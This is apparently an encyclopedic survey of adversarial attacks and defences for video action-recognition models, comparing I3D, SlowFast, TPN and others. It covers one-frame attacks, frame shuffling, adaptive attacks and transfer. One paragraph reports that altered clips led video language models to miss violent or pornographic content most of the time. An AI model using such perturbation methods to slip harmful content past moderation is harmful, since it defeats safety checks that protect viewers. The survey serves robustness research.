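In this version of SlowFast, the fast pathway reads all 32 frames and the slow pathway reads every fourth. The eight frames that both pathways read are the eight weak ones. A perturbation on any other frame enters only through the fast pathway, which has far fewer channels than the slow one. The fast pathway resembles I3D but has a temporal stride of 1, so it does not add its own pattern of weak frames.

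ir-CSN has a stride of 1 in both its first convolution and its first pooling layer, so it treats all frames alike at that stage. That did not make it robust. With a budget of 16, the attack fooled it on at least 75.4% of videos whichever frame it altered. The success rate rose towards both ends of the clip, apparently because the blank padding there makes a perturbation stand out.

#### Success rates

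Hwang and colleagues (2020) then attacked only the weakest frame of each model, which was frame 31 for I3D, frame 29 for SlowFast and frame 1 for ir-CSN. The untargeted success rates were:

| Model | Budget 2 | Budget 4 | Budget 8 | Budget 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I3D | 83% | 95% | 99% | 100% |
| SlowFast | 73% | 90% | 96% | 98% |
| ir-CSN | 60% | 79% | 91% | 97% |

An earlier attack that alters a few frames succeeded on 81%, 72% and 68% of videos respectively. It was designed for recurrent networks, in which a change to one frame affects how the network processes later ones.

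Altering the other 31 frames as well adds little to the success rate. In a later study by some of the same researchers, a standard attack on every frame with a budget of 4 succeeded on 99.7% of videos for I3D, 97.7% for SlowFast and 91.7% for ir-CSN. The one-frame attack came within 5 points of these rates on I3D, 8 on SlowFast and 13 on ir-CSN, although the two studies did not use exactly the same videos.

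A single altered frame is also hard to see, since it lasts only 33 to 40 milliseconds. Fifteen people who compared original and altered videos reported a difference less often than when they compared identical videos. They easily noticed the flickering attack by Pony and colleagues, and they often spotted the larger perturbations when they viewed the altered frames as still pictures.

#### Finding the weak frames without a gradient

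Adding random noise of up to 64 out of 255 to one frame at a time exposed the same weakest frames as the gradient attack, and 100 randomly chosen clips were enough to find them. An attacker with black-box access could therefore find the weak frames of a 32-frame model in about 3,200 queries, but the one-frame attack would still need a gradient or an estimate of one.

On I3D and SlowFast, a perturbation computed for one weak frame often worked on another, and did better than random noise. Perturbations also transferred fairly well between neighbouring frames on I3D and ir-CSN, but not on SlowFast, because its slow pathway skips the neighbouring frames.

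Weak frames recur every four frames, which simplifies attacks on a live stream. A universal perturbation that alters one frame fails if the classifier's window starts at an unexpected point and the altered frame lands in a strong position. Hwang and colleagues (2020) therefore put the same perturbation on four of every 32 frames, choosing positions that leave four different remainders when divided by 4, such as 1, 10, 19 and 24. Wherever the window starts, one of the four lands on a weak frame. Unlike Li and colleagues' class-selective attack, this one needs no training on shifted copies. When computed from 1,000 videos, the perturbation succeeded on over 70% of new videos for both I3D and SlowFast. However, its budgets were 32, 48 and 64, three to six times the 10 that GEO-TRAP used on Jester.

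### Shuffling the frames

If a perturbation depends on its position in the frame sequence, reordering the frames should weaken it. Hwang, Zhang and colleagues (2021) used this idea as a defence in *Temporal Shuffling for Defending Deep Action Recognition Models against Adversarial Attacks*. They tested it on I3D, SlowFast, ir-CSN and X3D, a compact 3D network that takes 16 frames instead of 32. The test set was 1,900 Kinetics-400 videos that all four models classified correctly, so accuracy without an attack or a defence was 100%.

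The defence can only work if the models still recognise shuffled videos, and on Kinetics-400 they mostly do. Even when Hwang and colleagues (2021) replaced every frame of a clip with a copy of a single frame, the models were right 62% to 69% of the time. A horse and rider on a farm are enough to identify riding, whatever the order of the frames. Shuffling also leaves some movement intact, because a few neighbouring frames end up in the right order by chance. Accuracy was higher on clips where this happened more often.

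#### Why the perturbation breaks

Two experiments with a budget of 4 separate the pattern of a perturbation over time from its position. In the first, Hwang and colleagues (2021) restricted how the attack could vary between frames. The table gives each model's accuracy under attack:

| Perturbation | I3D | SlowFast | ir-CSN | X3D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computed for all frames jointly | 0.3% | 2.3% | 8.3% | 1.8% |
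| Computed for each frame separately, then combined | 1.0% | 5.7% | 11.8% | 2.4% |
| The same in every frame | 17.9% | 27.5% | 26.6% | 8.3% |

Computing the frames separately weakened the attack only slightly. Making them all identical weakened it more, though it still fooled the models on 72% to 92% of videos.

In the second experiment, they attacked a video normally, then took one altered frame and repeated it throughout the clip. Each copy kept the perturbation computed for that frame, but only one was in its original position. Accuracy was 61.1% for I3D, 60.4% for SlowFast, 52.9% for ir-CSN and 45.9% for X3D. For I3D, SlowFast and ir-CSN, this was within about 10 points of the accuracy on repeated unperturbed frames, so the attack had lost most of its effect. For X3D, the gap was about 21 points.

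Li and colleagues' boundary effect, in which a perturbation fails once the classifier's window shifts, is the same weakness seen from the attacker's side.

#### The defence and its results

The defence goes through the clip a few frames at a time, replacing each group with consecutive frames that start at a random nearby point. With groups of three frames and a maximum shift of four, for example, frames 14 to 16 may replace frames 10 to 12. The model classifies ten shuffled versions, and the defence combines the results into one label.

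The best distance to move a perturbation depends on the model's structure. SlowFast's weak frames are four apart, so moving a perturbation by exactly four frames could take it from one weak position to another. Hwang and colleagues (2021) therefore limited moves on SlowFast to two frames. On ir-CSN and X3D, where perturbations transfer well between neighbouring frames, they allowed moves of up to 16 frames.

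The table shows accuracy with a budget of 4. The last column is for an attacker who knows about the shuffling and accounts for it.

| Model | Shuffled, no attack | Attack, no shuffling | Attack, then shuffling | Attack that allows for shuffling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I3D | 97.7% | 0.3% | 94.1% | 0.6% |
| SlowFast | 95.9% | 2.3% | 89.1% | 2.6% |
| ir-CSN | 88.1% | 8.3% | 70.3% | 6.2% |
| X3D | 90.8% | 1.8% | 37.6% | 1.1% |

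The defence restores most of the accuracy of I3D and SlowFast when the attacker does not account for it, and it lowers their accuracy on clean videos by only 2 to 4 points. It helps X3D much less. The defence barely helps any of the four models when the attacker does account for it.

Adding a second defence did not change this. When Hwang and colleagues (2021) combined shuffling with a network that removes noise, X3D's accuracy rose from 37.6% to 76.1% against an attacker unaware of the defences, but was only 0.7% against one who knew about them.

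### What an adaptive attack does differently

An adaptive attack takes the defence into account. A non-adaptive attacker computes the gradient of the model alone, so the perturbation suits the original frame order, which the defence then shuffles. An adaptive attacker shuffles the altered clip at each step, computes the gradient for the shuffled version and uses it to update the perturbation. Because the order is random, the attacker can average the gradients from many shuffles to produce a perturbation that works for most orders, a method known as expectation over transformation.

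Some perturbations work regardless of frame order, as the experiment with identical frames suggests. Shuffling the frames has no effect on a perturbation that is the same in every frame. *FeatureFool* (Tang, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack of this kind, which adds a pattern taken from another video to every frame and never queries the victim model. Without a defence, the attack fooled C3D and I3D on 70% to 74% of videos from three datasets, and shuffling reduced this to 62% to 66%.

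VCR-Bench, the 2026 benchmark, found that shuffling barely affects repeated sign-gradient attacks. Shuffling lowered the average success rate across its models from 93.0% to 92.8% for the basic version of the attack, and from 89.5% to 88.0% for a version with momentum. The benchmark normally runs the attack against the defended classifier, which makes the attack adaptive. The result therefore agrees with the last column of the table above and does not contradict the recovery in the column before it.

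Shuffling did lower the success rate of one other attack in the benchmark, from 87.5% to 66.3%. Plinskiy and colleagues took that attack from research on image-quality models. Cropping and resizing the picture cut its success rate to 24.5%, and rotating the picture cut it to 16.8%. Its perturbations therefore seem fragile in general, so the drop from shuffling is only weak evidence that frame order matters.

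Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *VideoPure*, tested shuffling against both kinds of attacker. They used 100 Kinetics-400 videos and 101 UCF-101 videos, with a budget of 4 and ten steps per attack. The victim models were SlowFast and a non-local network, which is a ResNet-50 with layers that compare distant parts of a clip. All results below are accuracies with shuffling in place.

| Model and dataset | No attack | Standard attack, unaware | Standard attack, adaptive | Temporal translation, unaware |
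|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-local, Kinetics-400 | 96% | 86% | 6% | 4% |
| SlowFast, Kinetics-400 | 92% | 80% | 4% | 5% |
| Non-local, UCF-101 | 95% | 84% | 13% | 13% |
| SlowFast, UCF-101 | 93% | 74% | 5% | 9% |

The adaptive attack here runs the shuffled clip through the model but applies the gradient as if the frames had never moved. This alone undid most of the defence. Averaging over 20 random versions as well lowered the non-local network's accuracy further, to 3% on Kinetics-400 and 6% on UCF-101.

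The last column shows an even worse result for the defence. The temporal translation attack combines gradients from time-shifted versions of the video to help perturbations transfer between models. It uses no information about the shuffling, yet it left accuracy at 4% to 13%, almost the same as without a defence. An attacker can therefore defeat shuffling without intending to, by using a perturbation that does not depend on exact timing.

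The one-frame attack is an exception. Even when the attacker had a budget of 8 and accounted for the shuffling, I3D kept 96.9% accuracy, SlowFast 85.8% and ir-CSN 82.0%, though X3D fell to 16.9%. This is probably because the attacker can adjust the perturbation but can't control where the shuffle puts the altered frame, which may land where the attack is strong or drop out of the clip. The shuffling still gives a defender little protection, because the attacker can alter all the frames instead.

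#### Shuffling a gesture

All these tests used Kinetics-400, UCF-101 or HMDB-51. Jester is a harder case because some of its gestures, such as zooming in and zooming out, differ mainly in the order of events.

Hwang and colleagues (2021) generated artificial eight-frame clips of a simple shape moving in one of eight directions, with the shape and background chosen at random so that only the movement identified the class. After a full shuffle of the frames, a small 3D network classified 28.7% of clips correctly, compared with 12.5% by chance. Moving frames only a short distance would do less harm than a full shuffle, but the result suggests that the defence could well reduce accuracy on Jester by more than the 2 to 12 points it did on Kinetics-400.

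### Attacking the optical-flow stream

A true two-stream model has another temporal weakness, because each optical-flow field depends on two neighbouring frames. In *Adversarial Attacks for Optical Flow-Based Action Recognition Classifiers*, Inkawhich and colleagues (2018) attacked the motion stream by changing the video frames used to compute the flow. The attacked model takes 11 frames from UCF-101, computes ten flow fields and classifies them with a 152-layer ResNet.

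To get a gradient, they replaced the traditional flow algorithm with FlowNet2, a neural network that estimates flow. The gradient can then pass from the class score through the flow to the pixels. If *C* is the classification loss, *i*ₙ a frame and *X*ₙ the flow from frame *n* to frame *n* + 1, the gradient for a frame in the middle of the clip is:

∂*C*/∂*i*ₙ = (∂*C*/∂*X*ₙ₋₁)(∂*X*ₙ₋₁/∂*i*ₙ) + (∂*C*/∂*X*ₙ)(∂*X*ₙ/∂*i*ₙ)

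The two terms show that altering a frame changes two flow fields, the one before it and the one after. Altering the first or last frame changes only one.

Inkawhich and colleagues compared three untargeted attacks. One alters all 11 frames in a single step. The other two alter one frame at a time, starting with the frame that has the largest average gradient, and stop when the predicted label changes. Only one of these two recomputes the gradient after each frame. With the smallest perturbation, 0.005 (about 1.3 out of 255 if the unit is the pixel range), accuracy fell from 74.0% to 25.7% with the single-step attack, 25.3% with the frame-by-frame attack that doesn't recompute the gradient, and 3.8% with the one that does.

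The successful frame-by-frame attacks altered only two or three of the 11 frames on average. With recomputed gradients, over 40% needed to alter just one frame. In one example, the three attacks changed the label from "rowing" to "breaststroke" or "front crawl". All three actions involve water, which may leave a distinctive pattern in the flow.

#### Transfer to other flow algorithms

A deployed system might not use FlowNet2, so Inkawhich and colleagues also tested the altered frames on two classifiers that use traditional flow algorithms, TV-L1 and Farnebäck. The success rates below are calculated from the published accuracies, assuming that clips the model already mislabelled stay wrong.

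| Perturbation | FlowNet2, single step | FlowNet2, gradient recomputed | Transfer to TV-L1, single step | Transfer to Farnebäck, single step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 65% | 95% | 6% | 1% |
| 0.015 | 68% | 99% | 16% | 12% |
| 0.025 | 76% | 99.7% | 36% | 49% |
| 0.035 (about 9 out of 255) | 83% | 99.9% | 57% | 59% |

Small perturbations hardly transferred, while the largest fooled both classifiers more than half the time. The attack that recomputes its gradient did somewhat better at the largest size, with 66% on TV-L1 and 64% on Farnebäck. But it checks the victim's label after each frame, so it uses up to 11 queries and is not a pure transfer attack.

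At the two smallest sizes, the perturbations transferred better to TV-L1 than to Farnebäck, possibly because Inkawhich and colleagues had fine-tuned FlowNet2 to imitate TV-L1. For the single-step attack, the order reversed from 0.02 upwards, and they had no explanation for this.

They argue that fooling the motion stream compromises the whole two-stream model because that stream is the more accurate of the two on UCF-101, but they did not test the combined model. If the colour stream still gives the correct label with high confidence, it could outweigh the motion stream when the system averages their scores, so the attack could succeed less often against the complete model.

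### TPN, targeted attacks and the order of the models

The one-frame results explain which frames matter within a model better than they explain which model is easiest to attack. I3D was easier to fool than SlowFast in the white-box tests, but in Li and colleagues' black-box tests, GEO-TRAP needed about three times as many queries on I3D as on SlowFast. This ratio was roughly the same for targeted and untargeted attacks and on both datasets. The two results can both be right, because Li and colleagues' models took 16 frames instead of 32 and their attack estimated gradients instead of using exact ones. But weak frames alone cannot explain why SlowFast was easier to attack in the black-box tests.

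Neither Yonsei study tested TPN, the model that resisted GEO-TRAP most. TPN reads its frames at one rate, so if its underlying network skips no frames early on, it should resemble ir-CSN, with no frame much weaker than the rest. That would make TPN harder to fool through a single frame, but it alone would not explain TPN's resistance to GEO-TRAP, which alters every frame.

The experiments on single frames, shuffling and optical flow were also untargeted. Changing one frame may be enough to make a model misclassify a video but not enough to make it output a label the attacker chose. Several patch attacks, which restrict the attacker in space instead of time, caused misclassification but failed to produce the chosen label. A targeted one-frame attack on the same three models, with the same budgets, would show whether restricting the attacker to one frame has a similar effect.

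The random-noise test would be an easy first check of whether TPN has weak frames on Jester. With 100 clips of 16 frames, it would take 1,600 queries, less than 4% of the average number GEO-TRAP used for a targeted attack on a single video.

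## Whether some models are more robust than others

Li and colleagues (2021) found that TPN resisted GEO-TRAP and concluded that it is more robust to black-box attacks than C3D, SlowFast and I3D. A low success rate justifies that conclusion only if the attacks suit all four designs equally well and the models rank in the same order under other attacks. Later work gives reasons to doubt both conditions.

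### TPN in the original tests

Li and colleagues ran targeted and untargeted versions of GEO-TRAP and the motion-excited sampler on both datasets, with three perturbation budgets. This gives 24 comparisons of the four models, and the attacks succeeded least often against TPN in all of them. Some of the success rates come from few videos, but chance is very unlikely to produce such a consistent result.

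TPN also has the highest robust accuracy. Its clean accuracy on UCF-101 was 74.3%, so after GEO-TRAP's untargeted attack with a budget of 10 it would still classify about 18% of all clips correctly. The same calculation gives 11% for C3D, 2% for I3D and 1% for SlowFast.

The models ranked differently under the heuristic attack. On UCF-101, it fooled C3D slightly less often than TPN in untargeted attacks and 7 percentage points less often in targeted ones. TPN was the hardest model to fool only on Jester, where its lead over C3D in targeted attacks was about 2 percentage points.

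GEO-TRAP and the sampler are also similar attacks. They use the same running gradient estimate and step sizes, and differ mainly in the noise they test. If something about TPN disrupts that kind of estimate, both attacks will do badly on it, so their agreement is weaker evidence than 24 comparisons might suggest.

### Whether the model or the search set the limit

The step sizes came from the sampler's original paper, which tested I3D and TSN2D but not TPN. Li and colleagues did not report adjusting the step sizes for each victim model.

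The search seems to have been the main obstacle. On UCF-101, raising the perturbation budget from 10 to 16 did not change the untargeted success rates on TPN, which stayed at 76.1% for GEO-TRAP and 75.8% for the sampler. If the remaining videos had needed only slightly larger changes, the attacks should have succeeded on some of them with a budget 60% larger. Success rates on C3D also plateaued, and targeted attacks succeeded more often there than untargeted ones, which showed that the untargeted search was missing solutions.

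One possible cause is that TPN is very confident on some videos. GEO-TRAP's losses use probabilities, which hardly change when one label is far ahead. In a model with two labels, if the correct one leads by 1 in the scores before the softmax, its probability is 0.73, and cutting the lead by 0.1 lowers that probability by about 0.02. With a lead of 10, the same cut lowers it by only 0.000005. Rounding can erase even smaller changes, so the attacker sees two identical outputs. Li and colleagues do not report how confident the models were or how accurate the gradient estimates were for each model, so this explanation is untested.

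An attack that uses the true gradient largely avoids this difficulty and fools TPN easily. *Breaking Temporal Consistency* (Kim, Son and colleagues, 2023) computed universal perturbations with a budget of 16 and full access to three models trained on UCF-101. A single perturbation made TPN misclassify 94.5% of new UCF-101 videos, compared with 98.9% for SlowFast and 98.0% for a non-local network. With the same budget, GEO-TRAP reached only 76.1% on TPN, even though it could fit a new perturbation to each video.

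The two studies used different versions of TPN. Kim and colleagues' had 101 layers, took 32 frames and was 93.6% accurate, while Li and colleagues' took 16 frames. Still, attacks succeeded less often against TPN than against SlowFast, by about 4 points in the white-box test and 23 in the black-box one. A small part of TPN's apparent robustness may come from the model itself, but most of it probably arises because its gradient is hard to estimate from outputs.

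Kim and colleagues' results also show that a single attack can give a very misleading picture of a model's robustness. They tried a second way of computing universal perturbations, based on shifting the video in time. It fooled SlowFast and the non-local network on almost 97% of videos each, but its success rate on TPN was only 6.9%, barely above the 6.4% of videos that TPN got wrong without any attack. Judged by this attack alone, TPN would have seemed almost invulnerable, yet the plain gradient method fooled it on 94.5% of videos.

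### TPN in VCR-Bench

The most recent comparison that includes TPN is VCR-Bench, from November 2026. Plinskiy and colleagues chose 100 videos at random from the Kinetics-400 test set and attacked the models with a budget of 8, allowing 20 iterations for white-box attacks and 200 for black-box ones. They published averages for 19 models. These are the results for ten of them, in order of success rate:

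| Model | Clean accuracy | Attack success rate | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAdaFormer | 79.96% | 49.50% | 40.38% |
| TSM | 63.09% | 54.91% | 28.45% |
| TSN | 67.84% | 58.41% | 28.21% |
| TPN | 63.12% | 59.63% | 25.48% |
| TSM with non-local layers | 62.64% | 64.22% | 22.41% |
| VideoMAEv2 | 84.12% | 66.02% | 28.59% |
| TANet | 60.55% | 67.03% | 19.96% |
| UniFormerV2 | 86.73% | 68.89% | 26.98% |
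| C2D | 66.93% | 69.21% | 20.61% |
| R(2+1)D | 46.96% | 76.92% | 10.84% |

TPN ranks only tenth of the 19 models by robust accuracy, although its attack success rate, the fourth lowest, appears to support the 2021 claim. VideoMAEv2 and UniFormerV2 lose a larger share of the videos they first got right than TPN does, but they start with so many more that they still classify more videos correctly under attack.

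The table includes only one of the four models, TPN, so it cannot directly test the original claim. VCR-Bench supports the other three, C3D, I3D and SlowFast, but Plinskiy and colleagues left them out of the published averages. They direct readers to the project's online leaderboard for detailed results for each attack.

The averages also seem to include few or no black-box attacks. No model averages more than 20 iterations, the limit for white-box attacks, although a black-box attack can run for 200. The benchmark does include a gradient estimation attack, for which Plinskiy and colleagues cite the GEO-TRAP paper, but they don't report its success rate separately.

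The benchmark's robust accuracies fit untargeted scoring, although the paper calls the attacks targeted. The ranking therefore shows how easily an attack can make a model give any wrong label, not how easily an attacker can choose that label.

#### An average of strong and weak attacks

In a separate table on defences, Plinskiy and colleagues list the success rates of seven attacks, averaged over the models. Without a defence, five of the attacks succeeded on 87.5% to 93.0% of videos, and the other two on only 9.6% and 12.6%. One of those two, StAdv, shifts pixels slightly instead of changing their values. The seven rates average 67.8%, close to the 65.2% average of the 19 models, so the model averages probably cover a similar mix of strong and weak attacks.

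A real attacker would not use the weak attacks. If TPN's average covers these seven attacks and the two weak ones succeeded on about 11% of its videos, the five strong ones must have averaged about 79%. The same calculation gives 65% for TAdaFormer. TAdaFormer still looks better, but its 49.50% average understates its risk from an attacker who picks the best method.

The mix of attacks could also change the ranking. Plinskiy and colleagues warn that some models and attacks may be incompatible, and they do not list the attacks behind each model's average. Suppose the five strong attacks each fool a model on 90% of videos and the two weak ones on 11%. The model's average over all seven is 67.4%. If two of the strong attacks did not run on it, its average would fall to 58.4%, below TPN's, even though the model had not changed.

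With a fixed set of 100 videos, every clean accuracy should be a whole percentage, but none of the 19 is. So the runs behind each average may have covered different videos, or sampled the same videos differently.

The sample is small. TPN correctly classified about 63 of the videos, so a 60% success rate for one attack would have a 95% confidence interval of roughly 48% to 71%. Averaging over several attacks narrows this interval only a little, because the attacks use mostly the same videos. The 1.2-point gap between TPN and TSN corresponds to less than one video, but the 27-point gap between TAdaFormer and R(2+1)D is much harder to attribute to chance.

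#### Does it matter how a model combines frames?

Plinskiy and colleagues argue that a model's robustness depends less on its family, such as convolutional network or transformer, than on how it combines evidence over time. Their results support the claim about families. The average attack success rate is 64.3% against the seven convolutional networks and 65.8% against the 12 transformers. Both groups contain models near the top and bottom of the table.

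The part about time has much weaker support. Plinskiy and colleagues point to TAdaFormer, TSM, TSN and TPN, but these models handle time in very different ways. TSN processes sampled frames separately and combines the predictions, so it has almost no temporal mechanism. TSM moves some features between neighbouring frames, TPN compares several speeds, and TAdaFormer adapts part of its processing to what happens in nearby frames. If temporal adaptation explains TAdaFormer's robustness, it is unclear why attacks succeeded 67.03% of the time on TANet, which also adapts its temporal filters to the video.

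The two versions of TSM are more closely matched, with clean accuracies less than half a point apart, but attacks succeeded 9 points more often on the version with non-local layers, which relate distant parts of a clip. This fits the idea that combining information from more of the clip can spread the effect of a perturbation. However, a 9-point difference on about 63 videos is only six videos, and the paper does not say whether the two networks were trained the same way.

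Plinskiy and colleagues also note that the attacks distorted TAdaFormer's videos more than those of any other model, and they conclude that fooling it takes more visible changes. The greater distortion may partly result from failed attacks, because an attack that stops when the label changes perturbs an easy video only slightly, while a failed attack continues to the last step. The attacks averaged 18.86 iterations on TAdaFormer, compared with 13.38 on TPN. Since so many attacks on TAdaFormer ran close to the limit of 20, a higher limit might raise the attack success rate more on TAdaFormer than on the other models.

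### When the perturbation comes from another model

In a transfer attack, the attacker computes the perturbation on another model, which avoids the difficulty of estimating the victim's gradient. However, this makes it harder to compare the robustness of different victims, because a low success rate can mean that the victim is robust or only that it differs from the model used to compute the perturbation.

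In *Boosting the Transferability of Video Adversarial Examples via Temporal Translation*, Wei, Chen and colleagues (2021) argue that video models differ mainly in which moments of a clip they rely on. They measured how much each frame of 400 Kinetics-400 clips mattered to six models (50- and 101-layer versions of SlowFast, TPN and a non-local network). One measure blanked a frame and recorded the increase in the loss. Another replaced the frame with the average of its neighbours, and a third used the model's internal gradients to find which parts of the clip influenced its output. When they ranked the frames by importance for each model, the rankings correlated weakly between models, so a frame that mattered a lot to one often mattered little to another.

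A perturbation computed on one model will concentrate on that model's important frames. Temporal translation tries to prevent this. At each step, the attacker shifts the altered clip by up to seven frames in either direction, computes a gradient for every version, shifts the gradients back and takes a weighted average:

*g* = Σᵢ *w*ᵢ · *T*₋ᵢ( ∇*J*( *T*ᵢ(*x* + *δ*) ) ),  with *i* from −7 to 7

Here *T*ᵢ shifts the clip by *i* frames, wrapping frames that pass one end around to the other, and *J* is the model's classification loss, which the attacker wants to increase. The weights *w*ᵢ are largest for small shifts. Each step requires 15 gradients instead of one.

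The attacks were untargeted, with a budget of 16. Adding the shifts to an attack with momentum raised its average success rate on other models from 40.6% to 63.5% on Kinetics-400 and from 33.6% to 44.8% on UCF-101. This fits Hwang and colleagues' later finding (2021) that perturbations lose much of their effect when the frames are reordered.

When a non-local network supplied the perturbation and TPN was the victim, a single-step attack with shifts beat other transfer methods by more than 30%. When TPN supplied the perturbation, the shifts helped little, and by less than 1% when SlowFast was the victim. Wei and colleagues conclude that the 101-layer TPN is less sensitive to temporal patterns. If so, its gradients already depend less on exact timing, which would make TPN useful to an attacker for generating perturbations but would not by itself make it hard to attack.

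#### Perturbations from image models

Differences in timing cannot fully explain poor transfer. Wei and colleagues' Image-to-Video attack, also from 2021, uses image models that have never processed a sequence of frames. On the same six model designs and with the same perturbation budget, its best version had average success rates of 77.9% on Kinetics-400 and 65.7% on UCF-101, compared with 61.6% and 48.6% for temporal translation.

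For each dataset, Wei and colleagues used one video per class that all six models classified correctly, so all six were attacked on the same videos. The table gives success rates for perturbations computed on a 101-layer image ResNet alone and on four image models together.

| Victim | UCF-101, ResNet | UCF-101, four models | Kinetics-400, ResNet | Kinetics-400, four models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
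| Non-local, 50 layers | 60.4% | 76.2% | 64.5% | 72.3% |
| Non-local, 101 layers | 71.3% | 71.3% | 56.3% | 65.0% |
| SlowFast, 50 layers | 57.4% | 62.4% | 77.0% | 76.5% |
| SlowFast, 101 layers | 50.5% | 56.4% | 74.8% | 79.8% |
| TPN, 50 layers | 71.3% | 75.2% | 90.3% | 88.0% |
| TPN, 101 layers | 61.4% | 52.5% | 87.3% | 85.8% |

On Kinetics-400, the ResNet's perturbations and the four-model attack both fooled the two versions of TPN most often. Perturbations from SqueezeNet, another of the four image models, fooled both versions of SlowFast more often than either version of TPN. On UCF-101, the four-model attack fooled the 101-layer TPN least often. Perturbations from AlexNet, SqueezeNet or VGG-16 alone fooled it even less often, on 22% to 29% of videos, but the ResNet's perturbations fooled it more often than they fooled either version of SlowFast.

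A model's depth affected its robustness as much as its design did. The four-model attack on UCF-101 had a success rate 23 percentage points higher against the 50-layer TPN than against the 101-layer one. TPN is an add-on to another network, so its results also depend on that network. To show that TPN itself gives protection, a study would have to attack the same network with and without it, and none of these studies does that.

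#### The order changes with the source

Kim and colleagues tried universal perturbations from both video and image models on the same six designs. For the image version, they trained 32 perturbation frames on ordinary photographs, pushing an image model's features away from those of the clean picture and also making neighbouring altered frames look different from each other. The attacker then repeats the 32 frames to cover the whole video. These are success rates on Kinetics-400 with a budget of 16, leaving out victims of the same design as the source:

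| Source of the perturbation | SlowFast, 50 and 101 layers | TPN, 50 and 101 layers | Non-local, 50 and 101 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| SlowFast, plain gradient | same design | 49.8%, 45.9% | 48.4%, 48.8% |
| Non-local, plain gradient | 52.8%, 50.2% | 39.8%, 37.9% | same design |
| Image ResNet, neighbouring frames pushed apart | 83.3%, 77.6% | 93.5%, 86.2% | 68.3%, 67.0% |

TPN was harder to fool than SlowFast with perturbations from the non-local network, but easier with perturbations from the image model. The image-model attack in the last row also uses a different method, but that could explain the reversal only if the method happens to be especially effective against TPN. On UCF-101, the success rate against the 50-layer TPN also rose, from 8% with the non-local source to 65% with the image model, the highest of the six.

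These rates may include videos that the models misclassified before the attack, since Kim and colleagues do not say that they excluded them. That would matter on Kinetics-400, where the models misclassified 25% to 31% of videos without any attack. If those videos were counted and stayed misclassified, the non-local network's perturbation fooled the 101-layer TPN on only 17% of the videos it had classified correctly, and the 101-layer SlowFast on 29%. This adjustment does not change which of the two models was fooled more often in either row that includes both.

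In *Temporal Consistency Constrained Transferable Adversarial Attacks with Background Mixup for Action Recognition*, Li, Ni and Pang (2025) give a broader explanation of poor transfer. They argue that a perturbation fails when the source and victim models have different boundaries between classes, because a change that crosses the boundary in the source model may not cross it in the victim. Their attack, BMTC, blends in background from videos of other classes, since a scene such as the sea is a strong clue to surfing for almost any model. Reinforcement learning chooses the background, which makes up 20% of the mixed frame.

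Kim and colleagues' attack makes neighbouring frames less alike, while BMTC takes the opposite approach and encourages similar gradients in neighbouring frames so that the attack keeps moving in one direction. Li, Ni and Pang criticise an earlier attack for making frames too diverse, which they say can cause gradients to conflict. Kim and colleagues' attack and BMTC both improved transfer in the papers that introduced them. There may be no single temporal pattern that works best against every model, which would make it harder to rank models' robustness by their response to one pattern.

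### FeatureFool and models of different kinds

FeatureFool, the query-free attack from October 2025, takes its repeated pattern from an unrelated video. Tang and colleagues find the frame with the most movement in that video, compute which of its visual details most strongly affect a C3D or I3D network, and use a faint copy of those details as the pattern. When they used a random frame instead, the success rate on UCF-101 fell from 70% to 53% for C3D and from 74% to 57% for I3D.

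Those higher rates come from tests in which the source and the victim were the same network. With the other network as the source, the results were slightly lower:

| Dataset | C3D, own pattern | C3D, pattern from I3D | I3D, own pattern | I3D, pattern from C3D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCF-101 | 70% | 68% | 74% | 66% |
| HMDB-51 | 72% | 65% | 73% | 64% |
| Kinetics-400 | 70% | 67% | 72% | 65% |

I3D was easier to fool than C3D when each network was attacked with its own pattern, and harder when each was attacked with the other's. The differences between the two networks are at most 4 percentage points, and each rate comes from only 100 videos, so these results don't justify ranking one above the other. In the GEO-TRAP tests on UCF-101, however, the success rate of untargeted attacks was 11 percentage points higher on I3D than on C3D. Tang and colleagues did not test SlowFast or TPN.

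The researchers tested two video language models, VideoLLaMA2 and ShareGPT4Video, which answer questions about a video in words. They altered 60 clips showing violence, crime or pornography and asked the models two questions about whether such content was present. On average, VideoLLaMA2 missed it in about 76% of cases and ShareGPT4Video in about 71%. An older attack that places a patch on the video caused misses in only 11% to 13% of cases, so the models evidently recognise most of these clips when the alteration is ineffective. The two models are built very differently from C3D and I3D but failed about as often, although missing harmful content is a different error from naming the wrong action.

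### I3D and SlowFast change places

The relative robustness of I3D and SlowFast also varies, as TPN's ranking does. The white-box attack on one frame fooled I3D more often than SlowFast, while GEO-TRAP needed fewer queries to fool SlowFast than I3D. I3D's reliance on a few frames helps the one-frame attack most. GEO-TRAP spreads its changes over the whole clip, so the number of queries it needs depends more on how well it can estimate the gradient from a few comparisons.

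The kind of noise can also change which model is more robust. In Ramesh Babu and colleagues' tests on UCF-101, dead pixels fooled SlowFast more often than C3D, while Gaussian noise fooled C3D more often.
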